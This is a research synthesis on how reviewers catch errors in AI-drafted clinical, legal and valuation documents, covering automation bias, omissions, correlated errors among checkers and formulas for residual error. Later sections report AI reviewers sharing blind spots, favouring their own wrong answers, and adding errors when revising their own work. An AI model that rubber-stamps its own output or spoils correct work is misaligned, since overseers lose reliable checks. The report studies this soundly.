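Software can record every word a doctor changes, so there is plenty of data on editing. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the vendor had this data for 960 notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and doctors left 14.9% of notes unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), an analysis of 207 clinicians, most edited moderately, 28 made very large changes, and only four accepted their drafts almost untouched.

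Many edits concern the facts of the case. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes written at the University of California, Irvine, between September 2024 and August 2025. Forty per cent of the edits involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some edits counted in more than one category. Doctors often added a missing dose or replaced a vague diagnosis with a specific one. The sample included only notes that doctors had edited, so the figures don't show how often a doctor read a faulty draft and changed nothing.

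Doctors also make drafts more cautious, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to". Such changes made up only 4% of the edits in Guo and colleagues' sample. But when doctors changed how certain a passage sounded, they more often made it less certain, according to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026).

Doctors interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described errors they had caught. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come in during the visit to talk about them.

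But not every edit corrects an error, because doctors may add information the model could not have had, such as a test result that arrived after the visit. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed edits to notes from 30,000 American consultations between 2023 and 2026. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. Several members of the team work for Abridge, a company that makes AI scribes and benefits if fewer edits are blamed on the model. The distinction is still sound, because counting every edit as a corrected error would exaggerate both the draft's error rate and the doctor's catch rate.

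Editing does not always improve a note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors supervised simulated consultations by an experimental AI system called g-AMIE. They often edited its notes, mainly to shorten them. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans.

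Doctors vary widely in how often they say they correct AI drafts. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of documents. While 41% said they corrected nearly all their AI-generated documents, 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. Doctors who correct few documents may have accurate scribes or may be missing errors, and which is true can't be determined from a survey.

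### One invented splint

In a very small study at a hospital in Seoul, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tracked errors from the AI draft to the edited note. They adapted Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, to draft the notes that emergency patients receive when they go home. Six emergency physicians each edited the same 50 drafts in a simulated records system.

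An audit of the drafts found six omissions and one invention, a false statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six physicians removed the statement, but the least experienced left it in.

That is a catch rate of 83%, but it is based on a single error. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the physicians had written their own notes on the same 50 cases before a one-hour break. A busy doctor usually checks a draft without having just written their own version.

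Song and colleagues don't report how many of the six omissions were caught. They looked at notes the physicians had written by hand and found that 21 of 36 left out the same items, which they took as a sign that the items were not very important. It could also mean that doctors and the model miss similar things, in which case a doctor's review would restore few of the missing items.

Three other physicians rated all the notes without knowing how each had been written. On a five-point scale for correctness, they gave the unedited drafts 4.45, the edited drafts 4.38 and the notes written without AI 4.20. These scores don't show that editing made the drafts worse, because the raters saw each unedited draft six times, and the difference between edited and unedited drafts disappeared when Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing. The edited notes were more concise, and physicians took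 a median of 32 seconds per note with the AI draft and 69.5 seconds without it.

### Which drafts clinicians choose to use

Clinicians can ignore an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message and write their own, and they usually do. Hu and colleagues' review includes one health system where clinicians used 12% of more than 21,000 drafts and another where they used 20% of about 9,600. One reason may be that fixing a bad draft takes too long. An analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, reported in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), suggests that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

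Clinicians also keep errors from patients by discarding bad drafts. In Chen and colleagues' study of Stanford drafts, the 132 that clinicians used contained 36 errors (0.27 per draft), and the 1,438 they discarded contained 989 (0.69 per draft). Discarded drafts more often had obvious faults, such as the wrong name in the greeting or no answer to part of the patient's question.

This comparison measures which drafts clinicians chose, not which errors survived their editing, so it isn't a catch rate. A draft whose error the clinician corrected before sending would still count among the 36. The error labels also came from the automated checker, which is a language model. When Chen and colleagues tested it against their physician on 100 drafts, the labels matched exactly for only half of them.

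The used drafts were slightly more likely to have some subtle omissions, such as not telling a patient to seek more urgent care or not listing the warning signs to watch for. One would expect this if clinicians reject drafts mainly for visible faults. But the differences were at most about one percentage point, and with only 36 errors in the used drafts, one or two messages could account for them.

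### Dictated notes, measured at every stage

The clearest measurement of errors from first draft to final sign-off comes from an older technology, speech recognition software. Many American doctors used to dictate their notes to it. A professional transcriptionist corrected the software's text, then the doctor reviewed and signed it. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated at two American health organisations in 2016. They carefully transcribed each recording themselves and compared their transcript with the software's text, the transcriptionist's corrected version and the signed note.

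Two doctors decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note. This standard is close to the definition of a material error.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
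| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by about 91%, and the doctors reduced the remaining errors by about 49%. Of the signed notes, 7.8%, or about one in 13, still contained such an error. Both reductions are net of any errors the reviewers added.

The doctors' lower rate does not show that they were worse reviewers, because the transcriptionists had already fixed the easiest errors and the doctors typically signed about a day after the text came back. They also seem to have concentrated on the errors that mattered, since they removed only 29% of all errors.

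Doctors had more trouble with missing words, correcting about 24% of the omissions that the transcriptionists had left. In one note, a doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, so anyone reading the signed note would think the patient should take the opioid every four hours.

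Even the researchers missed errors. Two people, each with a reference transcript and no other task, independently marked up 33 of the texts. Each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found, though most of the missed errors were minor.

These rates probably don't carry over to language models. Speech recognition software mishears words, and the resulting errors often look wrong on the page, as when it wrote "cereal" for "serial" in the name of a medical examination. An aspirin allergy invented by a language model looks like any other entry in a patient's record. Zhou and colleagues also had an exact standard for completeness, because they knew every word the doctor had said, and no such standard exists for an AI-drafted note or brief.

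### Finished legal work, and professions without a catch rate

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had law students complete legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the finished work without knowing which students had used it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

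In a later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools with students: OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. The version published in March 2025 included 127 students, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* (2025). Each student completed two tasks with each tool and two without AI, and the AI-assisted work was better on four of the six tasks (Michigan Law, 2025). The researchers concluded that Vincent AI did not introduce more hallucinations.

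This is encouraging for clients, who receive the finished work, but it doesn't show how much the students corrected. Good finished work could come from an accurate tool that the students barely checked, or from a poor one that they checked carefully. To tell which, researchers would have to count the errors in what the tool gave each student and see which ones remained in the finished work. The participants were also students doing exercises, who had no client and didn't have to sign the work.

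There are therefore no measurements of how often lawyers catch errors in AI drafts, and none for surveying, accounting, tax or consulting. It is unknown, for example, how often a surveyor would notice an invented comparable sale. In medicine, the evidence is limited to the six physicians in Seoul and one invented splint. In dentistry, even the error rate of the drafts is unknown, because O'Kane and colleagues found no studies of AI-generated clinical notes or letters in the field.

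## Why do competent reviewers miss errors in a draft?

To find out why reviewers miss errors, researchers have planted some and recorded how people responded. Most of these experiments used scans, data tables or video descriptions instead of professional documents. They suggest several reasons why a capable person can review something false and leave it uncorrected.

### Deferring to the machine

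Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. Sánchez (2026) reviews the medical evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* and takes the clearest estimate from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023).

In that experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

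Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. They were more than twice as likely as inexperienced radiologists to resist a wrong suggestion, but they still got most of those scans wrong.

These figures aren't estimates for ordinary clinics, where AI systems are wrong much less often and a patient's treatment depends on the reading. They also compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

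Wrong advice from a person may do as much damage as wrong advice from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. This matters when work passes through several people. The K&L Gates partner in *Lacey* didn't know that AI had contributed to the outline, but it had a trusted colleague's name on it.

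In a newer and smaller study, experience seemed to protect readers fully against automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. There were too few readings to establish that experts are immune.

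### Trials with language models

Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did.

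The researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations that half the doctors received for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the faulty ones was probably larger. The training did not prevent the problem, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had received it.

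Other trials found less deference. Sánchez describes one in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access would have done much better by copying its answers, so they evidently ignored some good advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial published in January 2026, compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help, looking for signs of copying. The notes were nearly indistinguishable, with no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot was usually right and doctors followed it. To measure automation bias, researchers need cases in which they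 know the advice is wrong.

### Staying close to the draft's wording

An editor starts from someone else's sentences, and a first version tends to pull later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied anchoring in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* with 30 beginners writing audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Each participant described one short video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four others. Some drafts came from a simple instruction to describe the scene, and others from a more careful system that used professional guidelines.

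One of the weaker drafts for a clip from the film *Tangled* called Rapunzel "the woman". A participant noticed that the draft had left out her hiding place and added it, but kept the draft's poor wording, calling her "the woman" again in the new sentence.

The better drafts contained subtle mistakes that nearly all the editors kept. One draft described turning a sheet of origami paper by 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. Another gave the wrong position for a circle on a diagram of a nerve cell, and two of 15 editors changed the description. But editors corrected a more obvious mistake about the direction of a fold.

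The mistakes that participants left in aren't clear evidence of anchoring, because an editor who never compared the angle with the video would leave "45 degrees" in place however it was worded. The participants were also beginners, and a professional describer who worked with the researchers did spot the error in the diagram.

### The effort of checking and correcting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that reviewers correct AI output less when correcting takes more work. The experiment's results, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), were more mixed.

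Participants recruited online looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure described as correct "according to the AI", and they had to decide whether it was. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

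The extra work of supplying the right figure made people more reluctant to object. They marked fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to supply the figure, and a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants found no effect on accuracy. Looking for a replacement may be a useful check, since someone who can't find a better figure may realise the original was right.

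People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, but that sum is too small to show much about how a professional responds to the threat of a lawsuit.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Similarly, a lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, but has to read it to work out whether it supports the argument. Research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also found that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

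In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed short briefs about company accounts and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but any reader would need to check the source to catch a false figure that looks as plausible as a true one, however carefully they read the brief.

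### Looking for something rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a visual target. They missed 7% of targets when a target was present 50% of the time, 16% when it was present 10% of the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time.

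Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one session. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal screening. Since the cancers were the same, the difference can't be due to some being harder to see.

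If this carries over to documents, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI drafts improve, though fewer errors could still reach clients overall. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, reviewers checking 1,000 documents would miss 35 errors if 500 documents contained one each, 16 if 100 did, and three if only ten did.

Experiments with many planted errors may therefore also overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. In Beck and colleagues' study, four of the seven figures used to measure performance were wrong, a far higher error rate than a surveyor sees after signing 200 sound drafts in a row.

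### Fluent prose as a sign of accuracy

Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether readers trust AI text because it is well written, as many people plausibly suspect. NEJM Clinician describes the danger to doctors as a "fluency trap", but the trial in Pakistan compared sound advice with faulty advice, and both presumably read smoothly. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to show some reviewers an error in polished prose and others the same error in clumsy prose.

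*Trusting the Tool* (2026) offers some indirect support, citing research on learning rather than checking. In that research, fluent help from a language model gave people a strong sense of understanding while they learned the least. Fluent text also lacks the odd-looking words that reveal many dictation errors.

### Noticing an error without changing the text

A reviewer may doubt a statement and still leave it unchanged. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, come close to testing this. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI system's score and reasoning for each quality, recorded how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away on a five-point scale. They warned the raters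 that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

The final analysis covered 26 planted errors in AI scores. Raters clearly disagreed with the erroneous scores 44% of the time and with sound ones 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so they often missed even the largest errors.

The raters revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But the raters had given their own scores before they saw the AI's, so keeping them was usually the right response to a false AI score. The low revision rate therefore isn't evidence that experts knowingly leave errors in place.

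With an AI draft, doing nothing has the opposite effect, because the model's text stays unless somebody changes it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, which is closer to this situation, both groups saw the same tables, and people objected less when objecting took more work. Some of them probably kept doubts to themselves, although they may also have looked less carefully.

### Why omissions are different

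Nothing in the draft points to an omission, so to find a missing comparable sale, the surveyor usually has to search the register, decide which sales are similar enough to the house, and compare that list with the draft. The surveyor can check three listed sales with three lookups, but has no obvious point at which to stop looking for missing ones, because a search that finds nothing may have been too narrow.

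In law, the missing item is often a ruling the court has to follow. Williams cites a New York judge who considers this a major problem with AI-generated filings. A citation check won't catch the omission, because every case the filing does cite can be real and correctly quoted.

People may be more likely to leave out a detail when they edit a draft that lacks it than when they write from scratch. One of the cooking videos in Do and colleagues' study prominently displayed an instruction to add baking powder, and both AI drafts left it out. Of the 16 people who wrote their descriptions from scratch, 14 included it. Five of the eight who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the weaker draft did. Do and colleagues suggest that the weaker draft's many other faults took up the editors' attention. The groups were small. Eight participants also said drafts had helped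 them notice things they might otherwise have missed.

Experienced professionals can be affected too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share the readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The test was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but the readers could see the whole image both times and seem to have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance.

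AI reviewers also struggle with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, the error was a deletion. Fatigue and carelessness can't explain that result, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

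### When checking less is reasonable

A reviewer who checks a reliable tool lightly might be using time well, and is at fault only if the situation called for more checking. Under the usual definition, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are complacent when they monitor a system less than they should and their performance suffers as a result.

*Counting the Bandages* shows how to work out whether checking is worthwhile. In its example, a lookup takes three minutes, so checking nine lines takes 27 minutes. An error that gets through wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every line therefore saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 4.5% (27 divided by 600).

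This reasoning holds only if the reviewer knows roughly how often the tool is wrong on the kind of work being reviewed. Williams notes that the American Bar Association's guidance lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis" for relying on a tool. A firm that has tested its tool on hundreds of similar documents may have that basis. A general impression that the tool is usually right is weaker evidence, because errors may cluster in unusual cases. For example, a model that values ordinary terraced houses well could do badly on a street with few recent sales.

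The calculation must also include other people's losses. Suppose an error causes the surveyor ten hours of trouble and causes the lender and the buyer losses equivalent to another 90 hours. The threshold for checking every line then falls from 4.5% to 0.45%. A surveyor who counts only the first ten hours will check too little, even if the calculation is otherwise correct. So will one who wrongly assumes that somebody else will check.

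Real reviewers seem to follow this logic only partly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, as they should. But even with an unreliable system, they detected fewer than people doing the task manually. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who began with three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors than those who began with three correct ones. Saving time also explains skipping a lookup better than it explains misjudging a mammogram already on the screen.

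Even a perfectly rational reviewer would let many omissions through. If a surveyor has to redo six hours of work to find a missing sale, and the error would lose the surveyor ten hours, the search is worthwhile only when the chance of an omission is above 60%. Counting the lender's and the buyer's losses too lowers the threshold to 6%, but the surveyor would still have to spend six hours on a report that the model was meant to speed up.

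## How do error rates combine when several people check the same work?

A firm that worries about missed errors can add a second reviewer, so that a surveyor checks the AI draft and a senior colleague checks the surveyor's version. How much the second check helps depends on which errors the first one misses.

### Two checks that each catch a third

Suppose a firm produces 1,000 valuations from AI drafts, and 300 of the drafts contain one material error each. The surveyor catches a third of the errors, and a colleague then catches a third of the rest. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured a catch rate for surveyors.

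The surveyor catches 100 errors and leaves 200. The colleague catches about 67 of those and leaves 133, so the residual error rate falls from 30% to 20% and then to 13.3%. If e is the share of drafts with an error, and d₁ and d₂ are the two catch rates, the residual error rate is:

e(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

Each further reviewer multiplies the number of remaining errors by the share they miss. Ten reviewers who each caught a third of the errors that reached them would leave only about five in the 1,000 reports.

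This formula assumes that the checks are independent, meaning the colleague is just as likely to catch an error the surveyor missed as any other error. That is unlikely when both people read the same page and look for the same things.

### The errors that survive the first check

Suppose that half of the 300 errors are easy to catch and half are hard. An easy error might be a sale price with an extra digit, and a hard one might be an invented sale that is plausible for the street. Each reviewer catches 60% of the easy errors and 6.7% of the hard ones. The average is still a third, so the surveyor again leaves 200 errors, but 140 of them are hard ones.

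The colleague is as good as the surveyor but catches only 36 easy errors and about nine hard ones. The colleague's catch rate has dropped to 23%, even though the colleague is just as careful. About 155 errors remain, compared with 133 in the independent case. A third reviewer of the same quality would leave 132, so three reviewers here do about as well as two independent ones.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is zero when the checks are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for it. If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is:

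m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent checkers, and the second is the extra overlap. In the example with easy and hard errors, ρ is 0.32. Catch rates alone don't determine how many errors remain. If two reviewers each catch a third of the original 300 errors, anywhere from 100 to 200 could remain. If 200 remain, the colleague found only errors the surveyor had already found.

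Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same true and false statements, then looked at which false statements each model accepted. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from about 0.25 to 0.42, depending on how the researchers read the models' judgements and which models they paired. The correlation in the invented example falls within that range, but two surveyors' errors might be more or less correlated than two models' errors.

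### Errors that every AI reviewer missed

Planted errors directly test the independence formula because researchers know what each reviewer should have found. In Litvak's test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers, 11 AI systems individually caught between 30 and 71. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. Together they should have caught all 100, but they caught 93.

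Some of the 11 systems were versions of the same model, so a fairer calculation uses only the best system from each of the five suppliers. If their errors were independent, there would be about two shared misses, still far fewer than the seven that occurred.

All seven were omissions. One paper no longer had its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. These are the extreme case of hard errors, since no reviewer caught any of them. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models on the papers three times, and the repeat runs found nothing new.

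Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand and did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were correct.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best system caught 71.6% of them, and six models running on the same reviewing software caught 83.3% between them. If the six models had missed errors independently, their individual catch rates imply that together they would have caught 99.3%. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because seven of the 40 planted errors that the researchers checked by hand were either ambiguous or not errors. The models may therefore have been right not to flag some of the planted errors they all missed.

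Pooling still helped in both tests. Correlation makes extra reviewers less useful than the simple formula suggests, but it doesn't make them useless.

### Choosing a different second reviewer

A second reviewer who thinks differently from the first should miss different things. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 documents written by a Claude model. A review by the same model in a fresh session caught 56 errors, and a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 64. Together they caught 85 and missed 65, but they would have missed only about 54 if their misses had been independent.

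Two reviews by the Claude model together caught only 64 errors, so adding GPT-5.4 helped. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as one review from each model, and the difference could be due to chance, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Software did the scoring, and Song did not check its accuracy by hand.

Gorbett and colleagues' results also suggest that a second reviewer who thinks differently from the first but makes more mistakes may not be an improvement. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

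More accurate models may also make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models. Both studies predate the current generation of models.

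A check may also be weaker when the checker wrote the draft. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images, without being told which model had produced each answer. Every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own than when it was another model's, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. A surveyor who asks a model to check a valuation it drafted is therefore probably getting a weaker check than another model of similar quality would provide.

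People and models may overlap less in what they flag. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 70 papers. On average, one or both flagged about 31 paragraphs per paper, but both flagged only seven of the same paragraphs. The human reviewers wrote most of the comments about novelty and scope, while the AI systems focused on technical details. This suggests that a person and a model make a useful pair, but these figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate because nobody established which comments identified real errors.

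### Nine reviewers worth about two

Correlation matters more as the number of reviewers grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts n correlated reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

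Kohli's panel of nine models is equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and adding any number of similar models would raise that to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimates that human panels are roughly twice as independent as the models. Kohli based that estimate on pooled answers rather than on following individual people, and sentence puzzles are very different from valuations.

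Even an estimate that accounts for the correlation between pairs of checkers can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. With only 17 such problems, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. But there seem to be some errors that everyone misses, and a firm that measures only how often two reviewers miss the same errors will underestimate them.

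### How effort changes the catch rate

A reviewer's catch rate, treated as fixed so far, also depends on how much the reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, the Claude model that checked briefs against company accounts caught 32% of the wrong figures with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every figure. Every rate comes from only 25 briefs, each with one wrong figure. The first lookup caught about twice as many errors as checking a random line would have, so the model was good at picking suspicious figures. The next two lookups added only 16 percentage points. With an independent 32% chance of catching the error on each lookup, three lookups would have caught 69%.

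One thorough reviewer can therefore catch more errors than several who each check only part of the work. Three reviewers with three lookups each would also use nine lookups, but even if they worked independently, they would catch only about 86% of the errors because they would sometimes check the same lines. In practice, they would probably all start with the most suspicious figure and catch fewer.

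This works only for errors that a lookup can expose, and not for omissions like Litvak's seven.

A surveyor who knows that a colleague will check the report may also do less. If the surveyor's catch rate falls from a third to a fifth, 240 errors reach the colleague. Assuming independence again, the colleague catches a third of them and leaves 160, compared with 133 if the surveyor had stayed careful. A careful surveyor working alone would have left 200, so adding the second check removes only 40 more errors, even though the colleague appears more useful by catching 80 instead of 67.

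If the colleague also relaxes and catches only a fifth of the errors, 192 remain and the second check has achieved almost nothing. If both catch rates fall below about 18%, the firm would be better off with one careful reviewer.

### Errors that reviewers add

Reviewers sometimes replace something right with something wrong. A surveyor might "correct" a genuine sale price because it looks too high. If g is the share of sound reports that a reviewer spoils, the residual error rate after one check becomes:

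e(1 − d) + (1 − e)g

Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI-drafted reports contain an error, and a surveyor and then a colleague check them all. Each reviewer corrects a third of the faulty reports but introduces errors into 2% of the sound ones. After the surveyor's check, 200 of the original faulty reports remain and 14 sound ones have become faulty. If the colleague catches added errors as easily as original ones, about 158 reports are faulty after the second check.

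In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates that a check does more good than harm when the reviewer's catch rate is higher than g(1 − e)/e, where e is the share of drafts that contain an error and g is the share of sound drafts the reviewer spoils. If 30% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer spoils 2% of sound ones, a catch rate of 5% is enough. If only 5% of drafts contain an error, the catch rate has to exceed 38%. A reviewer who improves today's drafts could therefore make better drafts slightly worse, because there are more sound ones to spoil.

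When researchers asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to 200 arithmetic problems, Reitich notes, the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. The model had only nine wrong answers to fix, and it must have made at least eight correct answers wrong. Newer models still add errors. In *SIRIS* (2026), models reviewed their own decisions about whether to keep recommendations based on flawed simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 decisions and introduced ten new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

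People seem to be better than models at revising their own answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same questions and a chance to revise their answers. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while models made helpful and harmful changes at similar rates. The people were not experts and weren't editing documents, so the result is only mildly reassuring about professionals.

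The harm also depends on whether anyone can refuse a bad correction. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that reviewed its own answers and rejected 35% of the correct ones. This did little damage because the model left 15 of those 18 answers unchanged when revising them, though the three it changed all became wrong. A junior surveyor might find it harder to ignore a senior colleague's correction.

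### When AI drafts with review beat unaided work

A firm deciding whether to use AI drafts needs to compare them with what its surveyors would produce without AI. If h is the error rate of finished unaided work, AI with review is more accurate when:

e(1 − d) < h

Here d is the combined catch rate of all the checks. Suppose that 15% of reports written without AI contain a material error (this figure is also invented). If 30% of AI drafts contain one, d has to exceed one half for the checked AI drafts to have a lower error rate than the reports written without AI.

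One reviewer who catches a third of errors is not enough, because 20% of reports would still contain an error. Two such reviewers working independently would together catch 56%, which is just enough. But any one of the complications described above is enough to reverse this result.

| Assumption | Errors after first check | Errors after second check | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks that each catch a third | 200 | 133 | 13.3% |
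| Half the errors easy, half hard | 200 | 155 | 15.5% |
| First reviewer relaxes to a fifth | 240 | 160 | 16.0% |
| Each reviewer spoils 2% of sound reports | 214 | 158 | 15.8% |

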